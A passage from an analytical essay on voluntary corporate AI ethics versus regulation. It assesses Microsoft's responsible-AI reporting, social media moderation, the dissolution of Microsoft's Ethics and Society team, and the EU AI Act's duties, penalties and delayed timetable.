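| Activity | 99% of employees completed conduct training that includes responsible AI; nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, and more than 450 of sensitive uses, from July 2025 to June 2026; more than 100 operations in 2025 by a team that attacks AI systems to find weaknesses |
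| System performance | A manual review of more than 2,000 images from one model, of which "only a very small number" were potentially harmful |
| People's trust | No overall score |
| Harm | More than 11,000 submissions to its security response centre in 2025, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases |

The activity figures are the most precise. The 450 sensitive-use reviews cover important cases, because a use counts as sensitive if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. But Microsoft doesn't say how many of those reviews changed or stopped a release, so the figure doesn't show whether the company adopts the programme's recommendations, which was Etlinger's first question.

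Microsoft mostly describes performance results in words. It reports that Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings, showed a "higher degree of resistance" to attacks and other risks, but it doesn't give a rate. It also gives no error rates by race, sex or any other group. It is more candid about a trade-off in its first image model, where the team made the child-safety filter stricter and accepted that it would wrongly block some harmless pictures.

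The closest things to a measure of trust are figures on use and attitudes. Each month, 72% of Microsoft's human resources advisers use its Copilot assistant, but they may do so because their employer provides it. In workshops with 131 students in India and Singapore, 40% feared that depending on AI would make them "stop thinking for themselves". That figure measures worry about AI in general rather than trust in Microsoft.

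The harm figures mostly count reported flaws and misuse, and the number of reports depends on how many people are looking. Microsoft classified 28% of cases as "not a vulnerability" and 13% as "AI-derived harm". It came closer to checking for actual harm in one investigation, after outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a record in the standard audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries in a separate set of logs and found no evidence that customers had been harmed, though it was investigating its own product.

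The report also contains some business results, such as human resources teams handling 20% more cases after they adopted Copilot. This is a benefit of using AI and should not be counted as a return on the ethics programme.

Microsoft calls trust "a key adoption enabler", and it already has a good way to test that claim. The team behind its customer-service agent runs A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a product, and halts deployment if the agent falls below a set quality standard. An ethics pre-check lacks this kind of required result. The same team could show a warning about uncertain answers to a random half of its users and see whether they were more or less likely to come back than the others. It could also check whether they made fewer mistakes, to learn whether the warning helped them as well as the company.

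## Company practice compared with regulation

A company could run all of these tests and ignore the results. A law might prevent that, but Etlinger wrote on a 2019 slide for the actuaries that regulation "will never be able to keep up with technology". Her examples were the European Union's data protection law (GDPR) and California's consumer privacy law (CCPA). She titled the slide "Four Provocations", so she may have put the point more strongly than she would in an essay.

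Etlinger's texts support the view that law is insufficient and that companies have to act where it has gaps. Her claim could also be taken to mean that law is unnecessary if companies behave well, or that it should wait until the technology settles down, but her texts don't support either conclusion. Companies that dislike regulation would welcome both.

In her guide, Etlinger tells companies to learn privacy law, follow emerging rules on AI, and write their own use policies where there is no legal precedent. These policies supplement the law. In 2021 she told The ConversAItion that the GDPR had made her hopeful because it is grounded in human rights, though she thought it a bit of a nightmare to carry out. She called legislation slow and said the US government had been "distracted" for four or five years. But she had "high hopes" for more consumer protection laws, particularly ones that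 would make harmful treatment of vulnerable groups explicitly unacceptable.

One of Etlinger's examples supports the case for law more than she acknowledged. A company may refuse to let anyone use its face recognition in criminal justice, while other companies scrape the same data and use it second-hand. A law could bind those other companies, but the refusal binds only the company and its customers.

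### Why social media is hard to govern

Etlinger discusses governance at more length in "What's So Difficult about Social Media Platform Governance?", her essay in CIGI's *Models for Platform Governance* (2019). In it, she asks why companies with so much money and technical skill could not do more about disinformation and hate speech.

By 2019 the platforms had set up trust and safety teams, written principles and checklists, and hired contractors who employed thousands of moderators. "Still, the incidents continue," Etlinger writes. This is a bit awkward for her, because the platforms had already done a fair amount of what she recommended in her 2019 guide. She attributes the failure to scale, language, a lack of shared norms, and business models.

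Twitter's users were sending 500 million tweets a day. If software misclassified one in a thousand, it would make 500,000 mistakes a day. Some would be false positives, where the software flags a harmless post, and others false negatives, where it misses a violent one. A stricter filter usually misses fewer violent posts but flags more harmless ones. Companies therefore pay people to review ambiguous posts, and some of these moderators develop symptoms of trauma or come to believe the fringe views they are supposed to moderate.

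Carole Piovesan, a data lawyer, told Etlinger that judging in real time whether a post is likely to cause harm takes a team of local interpreters. This is easier in a language with hundreds of millions of speakers than in a small dialect. If a platform left every region where it lacked interpreters, people there would lose access to it. Etlinger also doubts that platforms can obey laws that give them an hour to remove a post, since reviewers need time to agree on what it means.

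The platforms could simplify matters with one set of norms for the whole world, but Chris Riley, then director of public policy at the software maker Mozilla, told Etlinger that such norms would sink to the lowest common denominator and that trying to impose them would promote "cultural hegemony". She still wants countries to try to agree on governance, provided it can adapt to different languages and cultures.

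The companies also have a financial incentive to maximize attention. Their share prices rise and fall with the number of active users, the time those users spend and the content they share, and the companies owe a duty to their shareholders as well as to society. Etlinger says this does not excuse inaction. A non-profit network would also struggle with scale, language and norms, but it would not have the same need to maximize attention. Law could change that incentive, for example by restricting targeted advertising, but none of the ideas Etlinger puts forward in the essay would do so.

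### The "Napalm Girl" photograph

In 2016 Facebook removed Nick Ut's Pulitzer Prize-winning photograph of Kim Phúc, a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing a napalm attack during the Vietnam War. *Aftenposten*, Norway's largest newspaper, published an open letter accusing the company of censorship and abuse of power. Facebook replied that it was hard to allow a photograph of a nude child in one case and not in others. It later restored the picture.

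Etlinger calls Facebook's decision about whether to remove the photograph "a systems issue" as well as an editorial choice, because the company's algorithms learn from its decisions. If Facebook removes the photograph, its software may learn to remove other pictures of war crimes. If it restores the photograph carelessly, the software may learn to let through pictures that exploit children.

For any removal, Etlinger would ask why the company did it, whether a person or only software made the decision, which policy applied, how quickly it happened and how the user could appeal. She would judge the company's commitment over time by its "process, policy, resource allocation and transparency". This is sensible, because you can't judge a company's conscientiousness by how it handled one famous photograph. Even a conscientious company that rules on millions of posts will sometimes make an appalling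 mistake, and a careless one will get most decisions right.

But a company could do well on all four criteria and still wrongly remove a large share of posts in a minority language. Etlinger would need to add error rates to her list, and someone outside the company would have to check them. Her criteria also do little for the person who posted the picture. In the same CIGI collection, Pierre François Docquir writes that users have "virtually no remedy" when a platform takes down their content. Facebook reversed its decision after a national newspaper protested, but an ordinary user could not have counted on that.

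Etlinger suggests that platforms could have a secure way to share data about threats, because a burst of similarly named accounts on Twitter may be part of a campaign also under way on Facebook. Riley told her that companies find it hard to know what they can share without breaking privacy or antitrust law. She suggests that governments may therefore have to clarify those laws before the companies can cooperate.

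She also suggests that an outside institution, possibly a non-partisan industry association or a government body, could validate content. The platforms could then concentrate on how accounts behave, which is less subjective. She doesn't discuss the danger that a government would use this power against its critics, and that danger makes an independent body the better choice. Still, her willingness to consider a government body shows that she doesn't think regulation is useless.

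### When ethics costs money

Voluntary ethics is least reliable when it is expensive, because the company decides whether to bear the cost. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people who had taken on responsibility for ethics at large technology companies with offices in California. Etlinger first became interested in the subject when she heard boyd tell a story about a girl's Facebook profile. One interviewee said that staff are rewarded for revenue, launches and clicks. Another said that ethics never makes a company money but "can save you a lot of money".

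On that view, a company will pay for ethics up to the amount it expects to save, and will spend nothing to prevent harm that doesn't cost it money. Interviewees also said that investor pressure often undermines those who want to put ethics first, and that a fast-growing company may not discuss ethics until it is confident of surviving. Metcalf and colleagues cite an experiment by Fleischman and colleagues (2017) in which managers were less likely to step in when they thought a subordinate's misconduct was making the company money. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the commitment to ethics is "at risk of being absorbed" by the industry's older commitments, including its faith in markets. Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how often this happens, but most companies have the incentive the interviewees describe.

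Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The team was largest in 2020, with about 30 members. In October 2022 Microsoft cut it to about seven, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that senior leaders were applying "very very high" pressure to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined, but said the team was "evolving" and that more of its work would move into product teams. Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team in March 2023.

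Microsoft said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over the previous six years, both in product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, which remained open. This defence has some merit, since Etlinger also wants ethics inside product teams, and a company can close one group while it strengthens others. In June 2023, Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Outlines AI Commitments to Customers* noted that the company had recently suggested it would hire more responsible-AI staff. But Montgomery had attributed the 2022 cuts to the need for speed, and former members told Platformer that product staff often didn't know how to apply the principles without their help.

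In an earlier and more revealing dispute, the team warned in 2022 that Bing Image Creator, a text-to-image tool, could copy living artists' styles almost perfectly. It proposed blocking artists' names from prompts and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before releasing the tool in test countries, while Microsoft said it had changed the tool to address the team's concerns. The team had warned of damage to Microsoft's brand, a business argument close to Etlinger's argument from trust, but by the employees' account this was not enough. Microsoft was then trying to take search traffic from Google, and had told investors that each percentage point of the market was worth $2 billion a year.

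None of this shows that Microsoft was ethics washing, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it was, because a sincere company and a cynical one can publish the same principles and appoint similar staff. Etlinger knew this in 2019. In the abstract of her talk that year, *Getting real about ethical technology*, a description of companies hiring ethicists, publishing principles and issuing press releases is followed by the question "But what does it all mean?"

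The researcher Ben Wagner offered one way to answer her in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he wanted ethical frameworks to have outside participation and oversight, transparent decisions and standards that are not arbitrary. He added that ethics cannot substitute for fundamental rights. A company could adopt Wagner's criteria voluntarily, but it could also drop them when they became inconvenient. Less than four months after it closed the team, Microsoft wrote that people who design and run AI systems cannot be accountable unless they are "subject to the rule of law".

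### Does law have to lag?

Laws that specify technical details tend to become outdated. A one-hour deadline for removing posts, for example, is based on a guess about how fast moderators can work. Docquir says Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which combined short deadlines with heavy fines, left users with little remedy against hasty removals.

A law can avoid some of this by requiring a process or a result and leaving the method to the company. Since the 1970s, for example, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has barred lenders from discriminating by race and required them to give rejected applicants reasons. Congress wrote it for loan officers with paper files, but it also applies to lenders that use models. Etlinger imagines a mortgage lender that has to work out why it treated two similar applicants differently. The Act would already have given that lender a legal reason to do so.

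The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, partly supports Etlinger's claim. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models. But the main duties for high-risk systems did not need rewriting for each new kind of model, because they apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, whatever technique the system relies on.

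Article 9 of the Act requires the company that develops a high-risk system, called the provider, to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must:

- identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
- evaluate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse;
- take measures to reduce them;
- test the system before release against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance;
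- keep reviewing the risks as evidence comes in from actual use.

Article 17 requires a quality-management system with written policies and procedures for design, testing, data, monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents. The system must also include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Banks and other financial institutions can meet most of Article 17 by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law.

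If the invented lender operated in the EU, these duties would fill several of the gaps that Etlinger's guide left open. The lender would have to set thresholds before it tested its scoring model, so a conversation about postcodes would no longer be enough. It would also have to write down who was responsible for what. The Act requires businesses that use a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, so if the lender had included its policy against automatic rejection in those instructions, the client that ignored the policy would be breaking the law as well as a contract.

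The lender would still choose its own thresholds and could set a generous one. It would also need a data scientist who could find the approval gap and a manager who understood it. Laws, like principles, depend on competent staff, and the regulated companies in Deng and colleagues' review often lacked them. In *Innovating in line with the European Union's AI Act*, Microsoft describes preparing for the Act with cross-functional working groups much like the teams Etlinger recommends. It also says it drafted its internal Responsible AI Standard with an early version of the Act in mind, so a law can influence a company before it takes effect.

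It may have to, because the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026, are late. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were not ready. In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A system on the market before the date that applies to it is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. On that timetable, the lender could release its model in December 2026 and avoid these duties for years.

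The delay suggests that a law based on processes may be slow to take effect, even if it also goes out of date slowly. Technology is not the only cause of the slowness. Taylor Owen, who edited the CIGI collection, blamed "political will" for the failure to adopt simpler measures such as transparency about online advertising.

The United States is further behind. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no comprehensive law on advanced AI. The main federal proposals targeted the most capable models, so they would do little to regulate an ordinary lender's scoring system.

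### What law adds

Law can set a minimum standard that also applies to competitors. A lender that voluntarily stops using postcodes gives up $2 million a year while its rivals keep using them. A careful lender loses less if its rivals have to meet the same standard.

Outside inspection under the AI Act is a modest gain, because the provider of a credit-scoring system still checks its own compliance before release. But a public authority can later demand the provider's documents, test the system and order it off the market. Under Etlinger's guide, nobody outside the company has these powers.

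The Act also allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the high-risk duties, with lower limits for small companies. Suppose the lender could save €2 million a year by skipping the required work and faced a maximum fine of €15 million. If it cared only about money, the fine would deter it only if the yearly chance of paying the maximum were above about 13% (2 divided by 15). A large fine may therefore change little if regulators rarely impose it, though an order to withdraw the model is harder to treat as a business cost.

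The Act gives applicants a right to complain to the authority and, in many cases, a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. It does not create its own right to compensation, and the Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so an applicant who wants damages has to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination. She also has to know that a model was involved, which the lender will have to tell her once the high-risk duties apply.
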